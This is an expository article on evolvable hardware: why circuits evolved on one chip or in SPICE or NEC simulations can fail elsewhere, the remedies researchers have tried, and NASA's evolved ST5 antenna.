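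The experiment consisted of only five runs on a very small task, an AND gate, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on larger circuits. Simulation also takes up nearly all the time. According to Stoica's tutorial, JPL's chips evaluate circuits more than 10,000 times as fast as a simulation on a late-1990s PC. At that ratio, sending half the candidates to the chip only halves the total time. Sending 99 percent would cut it to about a hundredth, but the simulator would then screen out fewer of the circuits that rely on unmodeled physics.

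The same equipment can be used to search for circuits that work on the chip but fail in the simulator. In preliminary experiments, Stoica and colleagues found such circuits by selecting for a high ratio of hardware score to simulated score.

### Two halves of one chip

Garvie and colleagues, including Thompson, evolved circuits that steered a small wheeled robot. They used a different transistor array, a 16 by 16 grid built at Heidelberg University. During evolution, the circuits ran on the real chip while the robot was simulated. The simulator sent sensor readings to the chip and received motor commands from it.

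To test whether these circuits depended on their location, the researchers first confined the search to the top half of the chip. After 300 generations, the robot drove laps of its arena and avoided the obstacles. When they loaded the same circuit into the bottom half, the robot spun on the spot. They repeated the experiment ten times, and every controller that evolved in the top half failed in the bottom half.

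They then changed the test so that the program chose one half of the chip at random for each trial. This added no trials, since every candidate already needed several from different starting directions. After 500 generations, a controller emerged that drove the robot the same way from either half. All ten runs of this version succeeded.

Ten failures followed by ten successes is a clear result, but it is weak evidence about other chips because the successful controllers had already been through trials in both halves. Garvie and colleagues say the result "strongly suggests" that the method would also cope with differences between chips, but they had only one chip and could not check. A proper test would evolve circuits on several chips and then try them on others not used in the search.

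The group also varied the robot's surroundings. In a harder task, finding a colored target in a maze of cylinders, the program moved each cylinder by up to 3 centimeters between trials. It also added noise to the sensors and motors, at levels measured on the real robot. The researchers hid everything above the arena wall from the simulated camera, because a controller might otherwise have steered by objects in the laboratory that somebody could later move. The controllers they tested on the real robot earned between 93 and 96 percent of their simulated scores.

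A circuit's history can also affect its score. In early attempts to evolve a circuit that recognized spoken words, some configurations scored higher after repeated tests, probably because charge was building up in stray capacitances. These configurations spread through the population until a new variant discharged the capacitances, and the whole population's scores suddenly fell. The researchers solved this by loading random configurations between tests. Every circuit evolved after that kept its score over long evaluations.

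### Searching again when conditions change

JPL's engineers wanted electronics that could survive on spacecraft for decades, or on the surface of Venus at over 460 °C. They could not test for every kind of damage in advance, so they proposed leaving the search program on board and running it again when a circuit began to fail.

A standard example is an AND gate evolved in a computer simulation to work at 27 °C. NASA Tech Briefs reported in April 2004 that the gate's output became increasingly wrong as the simulated temperature rose to 180 °C, and that a new search at 180 °C largely restored the correct response. Stoica's tutorial shows a similar recovery measured on a chip at 240 °C.

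Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues describe a fuller set of hardware tests in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004). They blew hot compressed air onto an FPTA through a hole in a ceramic shield, waited until a circuit degraded, then restarted the search at that temperature. Each candidate took less than 2 milliseconds to test, and a run took about 20 seconds.

| Circuit | Temperature | Result of the new search |
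|---|---|---|
| Rectifier, which passes half of each wave | 280 °C | Restored, with an error about a third larger than at room temperature |
| Amplifier that doubles a signal | 245 °C | Restored |
| Filter that passes 1 kHz and weakens 10 kHz | 230 °C | Partly restored |

The new search only partly restored the filter. At room temperature, the filter had amplified the 1 kHz tone by a factor of 1.4 and favored it over the 10 kHz tone by a factor of about five. Heating reduced the gain at 1 kHz to 0.25 and the ratio between the tones to 1.6. The new search raised them to 1.1 and 2.2, so the filter again passed the low tone but was much worse at removing the high one than it had been before heating.

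The processor that ran the search stayed at room temperature. On a spacecraft it would have to withstand the same heat as the circuit or sit somewhere cooler. Above 280 °C the chip's switches stayed partly closed regardless of the control voltage, so no search could reconfigure the chip. Stoica shows another gate that recovered at 329 °C, so this limit may depend on the chip or on where the engineers measured the temperature. Keymeulen and colleagues add that the real obstacle to using such chips would be how soon they wear out.

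The same procedure can work around damage. Stoica describes a circuit that converted four-bit numbers to voltages. The experimenters disabled two of its cells by opening all their switches, and a new search restored the function with the remaining cells. In other tests they exposed chips to an electron beam and recovered several circuits after doses of up to 250,000 rads. But *On the Practicality of Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method* cautions that reconfiguring a faulty system does not always restore its full function, and that most studies of the idea have used simulators instead of physical hardware.

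### Conditions that nobody tested

Stoica's tutorial warns that an evolved solution is guaranteed to work only under the conditions in which it was tested. A rectifier evolved with a 2 kHz signal did not work above 10 kHz. Logic gates tested only with slow signals turned out to be slow, because nobody had specified that they should be fast, a requirement a human designer would have assumed.

Repeating the search under new conditions can produce a circuit that works poorly under others. The AND gate that JPL evolved at 240 °C worked there but degraded when the chip cooled to 150 °C. Engineers could store several circuits, each for part of the temperature range, as NASA Tech Briefs suggests, or monitor the circuit and repeat the search as needed. Monitoring requires some way to recognize a wrong output while the circuit is in use, and the circuit can't be used during the new search.

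Testing over an envelope of conditions justifies more confidence in a circuit, but it still samples only some of those conditions. A circuit that works at both temperature limits will probably work between them if its behavior changes smoothly, though an unclocked circuit with feedback might not. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's results with an attempt by Miller and Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers. When the program tested candidates on only some of the possible inputs, the circuits failed on the rest, even if it chose a new selection in every generation. The results probably differ because neighboring temperatures affect a circuit in similar ways, while a circuit that multiplies one pair of numbers correctly may still fail on the next.

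If mixtrinsic evolution produces a circuit that behaves the same on the chip and in the simulator, engineers can use the simulator to predict the circuit's behavior at other temperatures and voltages without building equipment to test it. These predictions are reliable only if the simulator is still accurate under those conditions, and agreement at a single temperature does not establish that.

The strongest guarantee that an evolved circuit will work on other chips comes from limiting what the search can build. A group at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory scored candidate circuits in a logic simulator and allowed no feedback loops. Its circuits therefore could not depend on the timing of particular gates, and would give the same logical result on any working chip of that model operated within the manufacturer's limits. Banning feedback loops also ruled out any circuit like Thompson's.

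### The cost in efficiency

Thompson had abandoned the usual design rules partly because a circuit free to use all of a chip's physics might need fewer parts. A circuit that must work on every chip cannot use properties that vary from chip to chip, so it seems likely to need more parts. It is difficult to say how many more, because the robust tone discriminator had a clock and the original did not, so their sizes cannot be compared fairly. Garvie's robot controllers fitted into half a chip whether or not they had to work in both halves, but in the runs the paper describes, the extra requirement lengthened the search from 300 generations to 500.

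Fitting each circuit to its own chip avoids the loss, and one industrial example suggests that it can also save a lot of space and power. Manufacturers normally make analog filters larger to allow for variation between components. A Japanese group led by Higuchi designed a smaller filter for mobile phones and used a genetic algorithm to adjust each chip after manufacture. According to Stoica, this reduced the filter's area by 63 percent and its power use by 26 percent, and 97 percent of the chips were usable. People had designed the circuit itself, and the algorithm only set its adjustable currents, using test equipment at the factory.

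A chip that has to find a whole new circuit in the field needs much more hardware built into it. Each cell in the array that JPL heated has 14 transistors for building circuits and 44 switches to connect them, and the search needs its own processor.

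## Was it worth letting evolution use physics that nobody had modeled?

Each remedy for fragility penalizes or forbids circuits that rely on one chip's peculiarities, so evolution loses some of the freedom Thompson wanted it to have. Whether this matters depends on how much evolution could gain from the unmodeled physics.

### What the design rules cost

Thompson pointed out that designing the tone discriminator on paper would require equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it, including all their electrical effects on one another. Nobody can work that way, so engineers divide a system into parts, limit how the parts can affect each other, and repeat this at larger and larger scales.

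In their 1995 paper, Thompson and colleagues argued that designing with a simplified model is convenient but has a drawback. If the model leaves out some property of the hardware, the designer must also stop that property from affecting the finished circuit. In a digital circuit, for example, waiting for voltages to settle keeps the model accurate but contributes nothing to the task.

Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesized in *Explorations in design space* that conventional methods cover only limited regions of the space of possible circuits, and that evolution can reach some of the rest, where it might find better designs. The best circuit in the whole space must be at least as good as the best one that obeys the rules, but a larger space also contains more useless circuits, and the search may never find the good ones. Thompson and Layzell's answer was that unconventional circuits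 may be easier to improve in small steps than structures that people plan from the top down.

People can also design with physics that digital design rules suppress. Thompson cites Carver Mead, whose analog chips, including an artificial retina, compute with the natural behavior of transistors. But Mead had to understand that behavior before he could design with it, which evolution doesn't need to do.

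### Sensors that nobody specified

Bird and Layzell made a different argument, based on the circuits that became radio receivers. They wanted to know how a search could turn existing parts into a sensor for something the organism or device had never detected before. Evolution similarly reused existing parts in the mammal's middle ear, where the small bones that carry sound descend from jaw bones, which descend from the gill supports of fish.

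Bird and Layzell concluded that evolving a new kind of sensor is practically impossible in a simulation. The programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each sensor and, to keep the calculation manageable, must leave out whatever seems irrelevant. Evolution can then use only the stimuli the programmer included. A simulation of Layzell's motherboard that left out the nearby computers would have given the circuits no signal to receive.

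According to Bird and Layzell, a device can form new sensors only if it is in the physical world and its parts have no fixed functions and are sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. Pask's dish of iron threads also met these conditions. Besides the ear, Pask grew one network that detected magnetism and another that responded to differences in acidity.

The argument about simulation is convincing. A simulator can contain interactions that nobody intended, such as the numerical error that propelled Sims's swimmers, but a sensor that relied on one would detect only a software fault. It is less clear that engineers should make sensors this way. The receivers had failed at their assigned task, and nobody needed a detector for laboratory computers. To detect something in particular, an engineer has to expose the circuits to it and reward a response. This means choosing the stimulus in advance, although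 evolution may still find an unexpected way to detect it.

The freedom that let evolution use the computers' signals also let it use the oscilloscope and the soldering iron. Bird and Layzell accept this, comparing the circuits to organisms specialized for an environment that hardly varies. They say that constraining evolution would make circuits easier to understand but would remove any chance of evolving new sensors.

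### Copying, checking and rare failures

A manufacturer needs a design that works in every copy. Even the oscillator that Thompson evolved in simulation depended on the particular random delays assigned to its gates. When Thompson and colleagues gave the gates new random delays from the same range, the oscillator performed no better than a random network. The circuits evolved on real chips were also fragile, to varying degrees.

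Evolved designs are also harder to check. Pauline Haddow and Andy Tyrrell, in a chapter of *Inspired by Nature*, edited by Stepney and Adamatzky, say that engineers usually cannot formally verify an evolved system, that is, prove that it meets its specification for every input. Testing every input is rarely practical either, because a circuit with n binary inputs has 2ⁿ input combinations. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has 2³², or about 4.3 billion. At a million tests per second, checking one candidate would take 72 minutes, and checking as many candidates as Thompson's run evaluated would take 34 years.

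Engineers can check a large circuit by checking its parts. One stage of an ordinary binary adder has three inputs and so eight cases, and an engineer who has checked them can reason about a chain of 32 such stages. This reasoning is valid only if the stages affect each other solely through their stated connections. The rules that Thompson dropped help ensure this, so they help people check circuits as well as design them.

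Short tests can also miss the sudden changes in behavior that can occur in an unclocked circuit with feedback. A five-second test would almost never catch a change that happened once a day, and testing 250,000 candidates for a day each on one chip would take nearly 700 years.

Thompson and Layzell argued that engineers can rule out some of these failures without fully understanding a circuit. Because the tone discriminator resets on every high pulse, odd behavior in most of its feedback loops cannot build up over many pulses. For critical uses, they also suggested placing an evolved circuit inside a simpler system that engineers could verify and that would reset the circuit whenever it detected a fault.

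The reset makes a sudden change much less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the state of the gates is not the only physical state that matters. Something in the chip registers the length of each pulse while all the gates are still. If it is a stray capacitance, a little charge might remain after each pulse and accumulate. The circuit classified single pulses correctly, so any such effect must be small over short periods, but it could still matter over months of use. The reset also doesn't protect against aging or changes in temperature, and it works only while the input keeps going high.

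### Was the evolved circuit really smaller?

Thompson claimed that the tone discriminator took up "significantly less silicon area" than a human design for the same problem would, but conceded that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

The comparison with a human design depends on what the designer is allowed to use. With a clock, a very small counter would be enough, but the timing would then come from outside the circuit. A fair comparison would be with a human design that also has only 100 cells, no clock and no outside components, but Thompson's paper does not include one.

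A rough calculation suggests that such a design is possible. A ring oscillator slow enough to time the pulses directly would need thousands of cells, but a short ring could drive a chain of stages that each halve its frequency. Eleven inverting cells with delays of 5 nanoseconds would complete a cycle every

2 × 11 × 5 ns = 110 ns

With 11 halving stages, the last stage would first switch after 2¹⁰ cycles, or about 113 microseconds, which is longer than the short pulse and shorter than the long one. If each stage took three or four cells, the whole circuit might need 50 or 60 cells. This estimate ignores the difficulty of wiring them together, and faster cells would require another stage or two. But every cell of the XC6216 contains a flip-flop, a one-bit memory, which Thompson's evolved circuits did not use. A designer who could use the flip-flops might need far fewer cells.

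By this estimate, evolution may have saved about half the cells, or perhaps none. The count of 32 cells for the evolved circuit is also slightly low, because some of the clamped cells still relayed signals between other cells.

The fitness function had no term for size. Thompson suggests that the small working core may be a side effect of mutation. A circuit that depends on fewer cells has fewer places where a mutation can do harm, so more of its offspring keep its fitness score.

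Haddow and Tyrrell doubt that counting gates is a useful way to judge evolved circuits. They say a good conventional designer can often match an evolved circuit when asked to minimize size, and that programmable chips have far more room than these small circuits need. Saving 30 cells on a 4,096-cell chip makes little difference. It could matter in a design manufactured millions of times, but such a design has to work in every copy.

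### Why the field shrank

Haddow and Tyrrell argue that evolvable hardware stalled because its methods did not scale to larger problems. After almost 20 years, they write, it was still solving problems the same size as those evolutionary computing had solved at the start, and its results seldom competed with conventional designs. By their definition, a method scales only if it can produce more complex functions without a matching increase in components, design time or computing, so evolving an adder one bit wider than the last does not count. John Koza's group evolved complex analog circuits but needed clusters of computers to do it.

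Haddow and Tyrrell also blame the way researchers work. Small steps led to publications more reliably than attempts at the hard problems, and companies grew tired of toy examples.

Whitley and colleagues instead blame the loss of Xilinx's XC6200 chips, but they are discussing only unclocked circuits evolved on FPGAs, while Haddow and Tyrrell are writing about evolvable hardware as a whole. Researchers who evaluated logic circuits in simulators never needed the XC6200, so its withdrawal cannot explain why their circuits stayed small.

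Whitley and colleagues also say that simulation dominates circuit evolution because manufacturers need designs that do not depend on a particular device. Manufacturers would have had that need even if Xilinx had kept selling the XC6200, so the chip may not have been enough. The return of open bitstreams has not yet settled the matter, because the iCE40 oscillators and tone discriminator were about as complex as Thompson's circuits and few groups have tried anything larger.

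Both papers give a favorable account of one use of the physics of individual chips. Small manufacturing differences make a clock signal reach some parts of a chip earlier than others, which limits how fast the chip can run. Higuchi's group, which tuned its phone filters in a similar way, added adjustable delays to the clock's paths and used a genetic algorithm to set them on each finished chip. Haddow and Tyrrell report that this raised the clock frequency by 25 percent, and that some chips could run on less than half the usual supply voltage. The algorithm compensated for differences nobody had modeled, but engineers had designed the circuit.

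### Where each approach survives

Thompson expected evolution to be most practical for fast signals, because each test would be short. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) supports this. The researchers evolved networks of 100 lookup tables to recognize handwritten digits, presenting a new digit every 0.32 microseconds. Each of 10,000 generations contained 100 networks, and each network was tested on 2,000 digits, so presenting all the digits took less than 11 minutes. The whole run took several hours, largely because a separate computer had to process the results.

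The researchers cut each image from 784 pixels to 32 bits to suit a cheap development board. An ordinary neural network could identify at most about 87 percent of the reduced images.

| System | Digits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Random network with a trained classifier reading its outputs | About 31 percent |
| Evolved network, with or without the classifier | Almost 60 percent |
| Larger evolved network of 500 lookup tables, in limited tests | 70 percent or more |
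| Ordinary neural network | About 87 percent |

The classifier added little after evolution, so the unclocked network was doing nearly all the computation. In another experiment, a network learned to repeat a sequence of bits three steps late without errors. It had no memory circuits, and the researchers attribute its memory to the chip's capacitance and signal delays.

A digit recognizer can be useful even if it makes mistakes, and engineers can estimate its error rate from a sample without testing all 2³² possible inputs. The researchers say that such networks can be much smaller and use much less power than embedded graphics processors, but they left direct measurements to future work. A clocked network on the same FPGA would be a closer comparison. The paper describes no test on a second chip or at another temperature, so it does not show whether these networks are fragile like earlier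 unclocked circuits.

*Self-Organising Digital Circuits*, published in August 2026, gives up analog timing. Its circuits have no feedback loops, and each gate is a lookup table. During training, the table entries can take values between 0 and 1 so that the researchers can calculate gradients. Rounding the entries afterward leaves ordinary Boolean logic that engineers can formally verify.

The neural network that configures these circuits can also repair them. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted the tables of some gates in a perfect adder to imitate radiation damage. After repair, more than 99.99 percent of the circuits' output bits were correct, even when the damage was up to five times as extensive as any in training. The repair usually produced a different circuit that did the same job, so an engineer who relied on a proof of the original would have to verify the new one.

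The network was less successful at building arithmetic circuits from scratch. On inputs held back from training, its adders got 96 percent of output bits right and its multipliers 84 percent. Formal verification would only confirm that these circuits were wrong. The circuits have only a few hundred gates each, and the researchers call the work a proof of principle. Keeping to Boolean logic has therefore made the circuits easier to check but has not yet solved the problem of scale.

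## Why do some circuits and antennas evolved in a simulator fail when they are built?

A circuit evolved in a simulator can depend on the simulator's errors and omissions, though not on an oscilloscope or the flaws of one chip, because the simulation contains neither. Researchers usually score simulated analog circuits with the program SPICE and wire antennas with the program NEC. Both are reliable for ordinary designs, but a genetic algorithm produces thousands of designs that no engineer would draw, and some of them fall outside the conditions in which the calculations are accurate.

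### What SPICE calculates and what it leaves to the user

SPICE came from the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s. Its input is a netlist, which lists the components of a circuit and the points, or nodes, where they connect. The program looks for voltages at which the currents balance:

sum of the currents flowing out of each node = 0

In a diode or transistor, unlike a resistor, the current is not proportional to the voltage. SPICE therefore starts from guessed voltages, replaces each component's curve with a straight line that touches it at the guessed voltage, and solves the resulting equations. It repeats this from the new voltages until they stop changing. To simulate a signal over time, it repeats the whole calculation for each short time step.

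The result satisfies the equations, but a real component might not survive it. In the standard model of a diode at room temperature, the current is

I = I_S × (e^(V / 0.02585 volts) − 1)

With the default I_S of 10⁻¹⁴ amps, 0.7 volts across the diode produces 5.8 milliamps, and 1 volt produces about 630 amps. A real diode's internal resistance would reduce the current, and a small diode would burn out long before it carried that much. The model's resistance setting is zero by default. The simulated diode can also block any reverse voltage unless the user enters a limit.

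An engineer would notice a current of 630 amps, but a fitness function based only on output voltage would not reflect it. Other omissions can be harder to notice.

| Left to the user | What can go wrong in an evolved circuit | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on current, voltage and power | A component works far beyond its ratings | Reject any candidate that exceeds them |
| Resistance and capacitance of the wiring | The circuit is faster than a real one could be | Add estimated values to every connection |
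| Differences between components | The circuit needs two exactly equal transistors | Vary the component values between tests |
| The signal source and the load | The circuit draws unlimited current from its input, or fails when connected to anything | Simulate a realistic source and load |

John Koza's genetic programming relies on the circuit simulator SPICE, according to *Intrinsic Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using a CMOS FPTA Chip* (Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel, 2003). Koza's group gave a very poor score to any circuit that SPICE could not simulate. This removes circuits for which the calculation fails, but it does not remove one with a diode carrying 630 amps, because SPICE can simulate that without difficulty.

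### Circuits that passed only one test

For years, hardly anyone manufactured such circuits to check them. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues complain that researchers evolving transistor circuits had concentrated on getting the right response and neglected what a practical circuit needs. Their paper includes a demonstration in silicon, and they write that nobody had previously fabricated a chip with a circuit topology (the pattern of connections) designed by evolution.

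JPL's transistor array was a cheaper way to test simulated designs in hardware, and one of the best simulated AND gates failed there. Stoica and colleagues attribute such failures to mismatches between the models and the hardware and to limitations of the simulator and test equipment.

Mrazek and Vasicek describe a simulator that Zaloudek's group wrote to score transistor circuits quickly. It approximated the transistors so roughly that many of the evolved circuits did not work correctly. Walker's group instead used the more accurate SPICE simulator and saved time by running it on a cluster of computers.

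Martin Trefzer found the opposite mismatch when evolving logic gates on Heidelberg University's transistor array. The circuits worked on the chip, but about half of them failed in an analog simulator. Mrazek and Vasicek say that many of them relied on properties of the array.

One remedy is to simulate only circuits that an existing chip can implement. Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues had JPL's first array made so that they could evolve a circuit in a simulated copy of the array, then load it into the real one and find out within minutes whether it worked. The search can't use components the chip lacks. Trefzer's dissertation, *Evolution von Transistorschaltungen* (2006), describes software that can model such arrays as well as run experiments on them. Some of the dissertation's evolved circuits had schematics clear enough for a person to read, which makes unrealistic operating conditions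 easier to spot. Mixtrinsic evolution goes further by testing circuits both in simulation and on real hardware during the search.

Some researchers still test evolved circuits only in simulation. *SpiceMixer* (2025) evolves netlists by pruning, mutating and combining them, and scores each one in the circuit simulator SPICE. It produced an inverter, a NAND gate, a latch (a one-bit memory) and an analog circuit that identified the species of 89 percent of the irises in a standard test set. The paper compares these results with those of other design methods, but not with measurements of built circuits. The 89 percent is therefore evidence about how well the search method works in simulation, and a physical chip might do worse.

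### How NEC simulates an antenna

Lawrence Livermore Laboratory developed NEC, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, for the US Navy and Air Force. The program divides each wire into short straight segments, whose currents are the unknowns. A current on one segment produces an electric field at all the others. On a perfect conductor the total field along the surface must be zero, apart from the voltage applied at the feed point, where the cable connects. Writing this condition for every segment gives a set of linear equations,

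Z × I = V

where I lists the unknown currents, V lists the applied voltages, and each entry of the matrix Z describes how strongly one segment affects another. Once the program has solved for the currents, it adds up their effects in every direction to get the radiation pattern.

The NEC-2 manual's *Structure Modeling Guidelines* recommend that a segment normally be shorter than a tenth of a wavelength, because the program computes the current only at the segment's center. A segment should also be longer than about a thousandth of a wavelength. NEC describes the current along each segment as a constant plus a sine and a cosine. On a segment a thousandth of a wavelength long, the cosine falls from 1 at the center by only five parts in a million at the ends, so the computer has great difficulty separating it from the constant.

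The thickness of the wire also limits how short a segment can be. In its standard mode, NEC treats the current as a thin thread along the wire's axis. To keep errors below 1 percent, each segment must be at least eight times as long as the wire's radius, or at least twice the radius in a mode designed for thicker wires. So dividing a wire into ever shorter segments, the usual way to expose a numerical error, eventually makes the answer worse. Linden (1997) warns about this in *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms*. At 8.47 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 35 millimeters, the two standard rules require a wire with a radius of 0.32 millimeters to have segments between 2.6 and 3.5 millimeters long.

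Sharp bends cause a related problem. If two segments of length Δ and radius a meet at an angle θ, the center of one lies at a distance of

(Δ / 2) × sin θ

from the axis of the other. When this is less than a, the point at which NEC calculates the field is inside the neighboring wire, and the guidelines say that the results are meaningless. For segments eight times as long as their radius, this happens at angles below about 14 degrees.

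Finally, NEC lets current pass between wires only where their ends meet. It treats two wires that cross in the middle as insulated from each other, but in an antenna built from bare wire they would touch. A program that places wires at random angles can easily create such a crossing, whereas a person drawing an antenna would avoid it or add a junction.

### The average gain test

Antenna engineers check a model by asking whether it radiates as much power as it receives. The gain of an antenna in some direction compares the power it sends that way with what it would send if it spread its input power evenly over the whole sphere. Engineers usually express gain in decibels (dBi), as 10 × log₁₀ of this ratio. An antenna can increase its gain in one direction only by sending less power in others. If nothing is lost as heat, then

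average gain over the sphere = radiated power / input power = 1

where the average is of the plain ratios, before anyone converts them to decibels. If the antenna stands on an infinite, perfectly conducting ground, all the power goes into the upper half of the sphere and the average there should be 2.

NEC calculates the two powers differently, which is why they can disagree. The input power comes from the voltage and current at the feed point, and the radiated power comes from the currents on all the wires. Suppose NEC reports a gain of 8.0 dBi and the average comes out at 1.5. The simulated antenna is radiating half as much power again as it receives. Its gain is too high by

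10 × log₁₀(1.5) = 1.76 dB

so a better estimate is about 6.2 dBi. A sound design with a gain of 7.0 dBi would have lost to this one in a search for the highest score.

Cebik's *The Average Gain Test* gives a real example of such an error. A dipole (a straight antenna fed in the middle) designed for 14 megahertz stood parallel to a shorter, unconnected wire, and both were one inch thick. Cebik moved the shorter wire closer to the dipole and recorded NEC's results. The last column applies the correction above to those results.

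| Distance between the wires | Reported gain (dBi) | Average gain | Corrected gain (dBi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 inches | 2.2 | 1.0003 | 2.2 |
| 4 inches | 2.4 | 1.0628 | 2.1 |
| 2 inches | 3.3 | 1.2942 | 2.2 |

The true gain hardly changed, but the reported gain rose by 1.1 dB. A genetic algorithm that could vary the distance between the wires and was scored on reported gain would push them together. Because the error grows steadily as the wires get closer, each small move toward the bad design would raise the score. NEC's limit on thick segments is also gradual. *Within the Lines*, an article on NEC-2's limits, says that nothing sudden happens as a model approaches it.

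Cebik found this error in an antenna that a person had drawn. This fault in the program is well documented, but the claim that a search would exploit it is an inference from how selection works.

NEC can also underestimate the gain of a good antenna. Cebik modeled a folded dipole, a long narrow loop, with one thick side and one thin side. NEC-2 calculated a gain of 0.97 dBi, while a different program and the usual theory both gave a value near 2.2. The average gain was 0.75, and correcting for that gives 2.2. *NEC2 simulations*, a set of amateur comparisons with measured antennas, also found NEC-2's normal gain figure seriously wrong for folded dipoles. The shape of the radiation pattern was mostly right, so the gain could be calculated from the pattern instead. A search that used the normal figure would discard these antennas, probably without anyone noticing.

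Adding the average gain test to a search takes fairly little extra computation, because the slow step, solving for the currents, also supplies the radiation pattern. The program has to set all resistances to zero first, because real losses could otherwise cancel an error in the opposite direction. *The Average Gain Test Revisited* explains that people who use a public-domain version of NEC-2 have to set up the test themselves.

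But a bad model can pass this test. Cebik regards an average gain between 0.95 and 1.05 as a sign that a model is probably very accurate, but gives several exceptions. A square loop with thick horizontal wires and thin vertical ones had an average gain of 0.99, but its calculated impedance (its opposition to the alternating current at the feed point) was quite wrong and changed with the number of segments. Another antenna, with sharp corners between thick and thin wires, scored 0.96 although its results didn't converge at any number of segments. Because averaging over the sphere checks only the total power, it can't detect power that the model sends in the wrong direction.

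A second simulator is a useful further check if it works differently. NEC-4 and NEC-5 enforce the condition on the electric field by different methods, so comparing their results can reveal errors (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2020).

### A score slightly above the maximum

In *Automated Synthesis of a Fixed-Length Loaded Symmetric Dipole Antenna* (2007), Koza, Al-Sakran and colleagues evolved a long dipole with capacitors and inductors inserted along it. Its fitness was the gain that NEC-4 reported in one plane at one frequency, which is the kind of score that can favor antennas that fail when built. Antennas that NEC-4 could not simulate got a very poor score. The population was about 240,000, and the best antenna appeared in generation 31, after more than seven million candidates.

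Koza and colleagues estimate the highest practical gain of a dipole L wavelengths long as 10 × log₁₀(2L). Their winning antenna was 8.7 wavelengths long and scored 12.43 dBi, slightly above the 12.406 dBi that the formula gives for that length.

The winner's score exceeds the maximum by only 0.024 dB, and the maximum is an estimate that assumes the same current all along the antenna, so the excess is poor evidence of a loophole. An antenna can pass Cebik's test with an average gain as high as 1.05, which would mean that NEC had overstated its gain by 0.2 dB. The winner's average gain would be better evidence of whether its score was real, but the fitness function did not include it.

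Optimizing for a single frequency had a clearer effect. Koza's group wanted to beat a commercial 12 dBi antenna sold for the 2,400 to 2,500 megahertz band, and optimized theirs for the middle of that band. Its simulated gain at the two ends was 11.39 and 10.34 dBi. The commercial antenna's data sheet gave only its peak gain, so the group could not compare the two antennas at the ends of the band.

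### NASA's evolved antenna

Many antennas evolved in NEC have performed much as predicted. Linden evolved Yagi antennas, the type with parallel rods often seen on rooftops, and measurements confirmed that they had about 1 dB more gain than conventional ones. The best-known success is the antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission of three small satellites to study Earth's magnetosphere.

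*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists requirements that the antenna weigh less than 165 grams and fit within 15.24 centimeters in height and diameter. It had to transmit at 8,470 megahertz and receive at about 7,209 megahertz. Its gain had to be at least 0 dBic at all angles from 40 to 80 degrees from the antenna's axis. The "c" in dBic stands for circular polarization, in which the electric field rotates as the wave travels.

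There was also a limit on the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which measures how much of the signal reflects back into the cable because the antenna does not match it. If Γ is the fraction of the voltage that reflects, then

VSWR = (1 + |Γ|) / (1 − |Γ|)

A perfect match gives 1. The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving.

The group wrote two evolutionary programs. In the one that produced the most successful antenna, each candidate was a small program of drawing commands, such as "go forward one centimeter, laying wire" or "turn 30 degrees". The commands drew one arm, which could branch, and the computer added three rotated copies. The program then tried to minimize

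F = VSWR term × gain term × outlier term

The VSWR term multiplied together one value for each frequency. For receiving, this value was

1.1 if VSWR is below 1.1

VSWR if it is between 1.1 and 1.25

VSWR + 2 × (VSWR − 1.25) if it is above 1.25

so an antenna with a receiving VSWR of 1.5, right at the limit, counted as if it had 2.0. The other two terms checked the gain every 5 degrees, out to 90 degrees from the axis. The gain term started at 1 and grew by a tenth of every shortfall below 0.5 dBic. The outlier term also started at 1, and added 0.1 for every direction in which the gain was below about 0 dBic.

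This score has a ceiling, unlike the one Koza's group used. Raising the gain in a given direction above 0.5 dBic does not improve the score, so beyond that point the search does not favor wire shapes for which NEC exaggerates the gain. An exaggerated gain could still help a poor antenna reach the ceiling. Lohn and colleagues set the target half a decibel above the requirement to allow for simulation errors.

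In informal accounts of antenna evolution, simulated wires that cross or nearly touch sometimes produce a negative resistance, which is impossible for an antenna that only receives power from its cable. With a resistance of −40 ohms and a 50-ohm cable, |Γ| is 9 and the VSWR is −1.25. A formula that counts any VSWR below 1.1 as 1.1 would give this impossible result the best possible VSWR score, so a program that uses such a formula has to reject negative values first.

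Lohn and colleagues also guarded against designs that nobody could build accurately enough. The computer simulated each antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

The simulation still had one known inaccuracy, which was that it replaced the satellite's body with an infinite metal sheet. The body reflects radio waves, but it was 13 to 15 wavelengths across and slow to simulate. In Linden's 1997 thesis, a bent-wire antenna had a predicted variation in gain of about 1 dB over an infinite sheet. On a real sheet 1.2 meters square, the measured variation was about 5 dB, because waves reflected from the edges. When Linden simulated the finite sheet, the predicted peaks and dips were in the right places. But that simulation took over 24 hours instead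 of a few seconds, and a typical successful run needed about 3,750 simulations, which would have taken ten years. A neural network trained to imitate the simulator might be fast enough, but it would add errors. For ST5, the researchers evolved antennas over the infinite sheet, then simulated the best ones on a finite sheet with the size and shape of the satellite's top.

Lohn and colleagues built the winner of each program and measured the branching one in an anechoic chamber, a room with walls that absorb radio waves, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Its gain met the requirements, but its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that proper matching would bring the VSWR within the limits. Their statement that the antenna was fully compliant therefore rested partly on prediction. A contractor's hand-designed antenna did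 not strictly meet the gain requirement, although the mission's managers had accepted it. Lohn and colleagues estimated that the first evolved prototype took three person-months and the contractor's took five.

NASA changed the requirements while the evolved antennas were undergoing flight tests. A lower orbit meant the antenna also had to work close to its axis, where the first design's gain fell steeply. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, says the evolutionary programs needed only minimal changes. The new search produced another antenna, which launched on the satellites on March 22, 2006.

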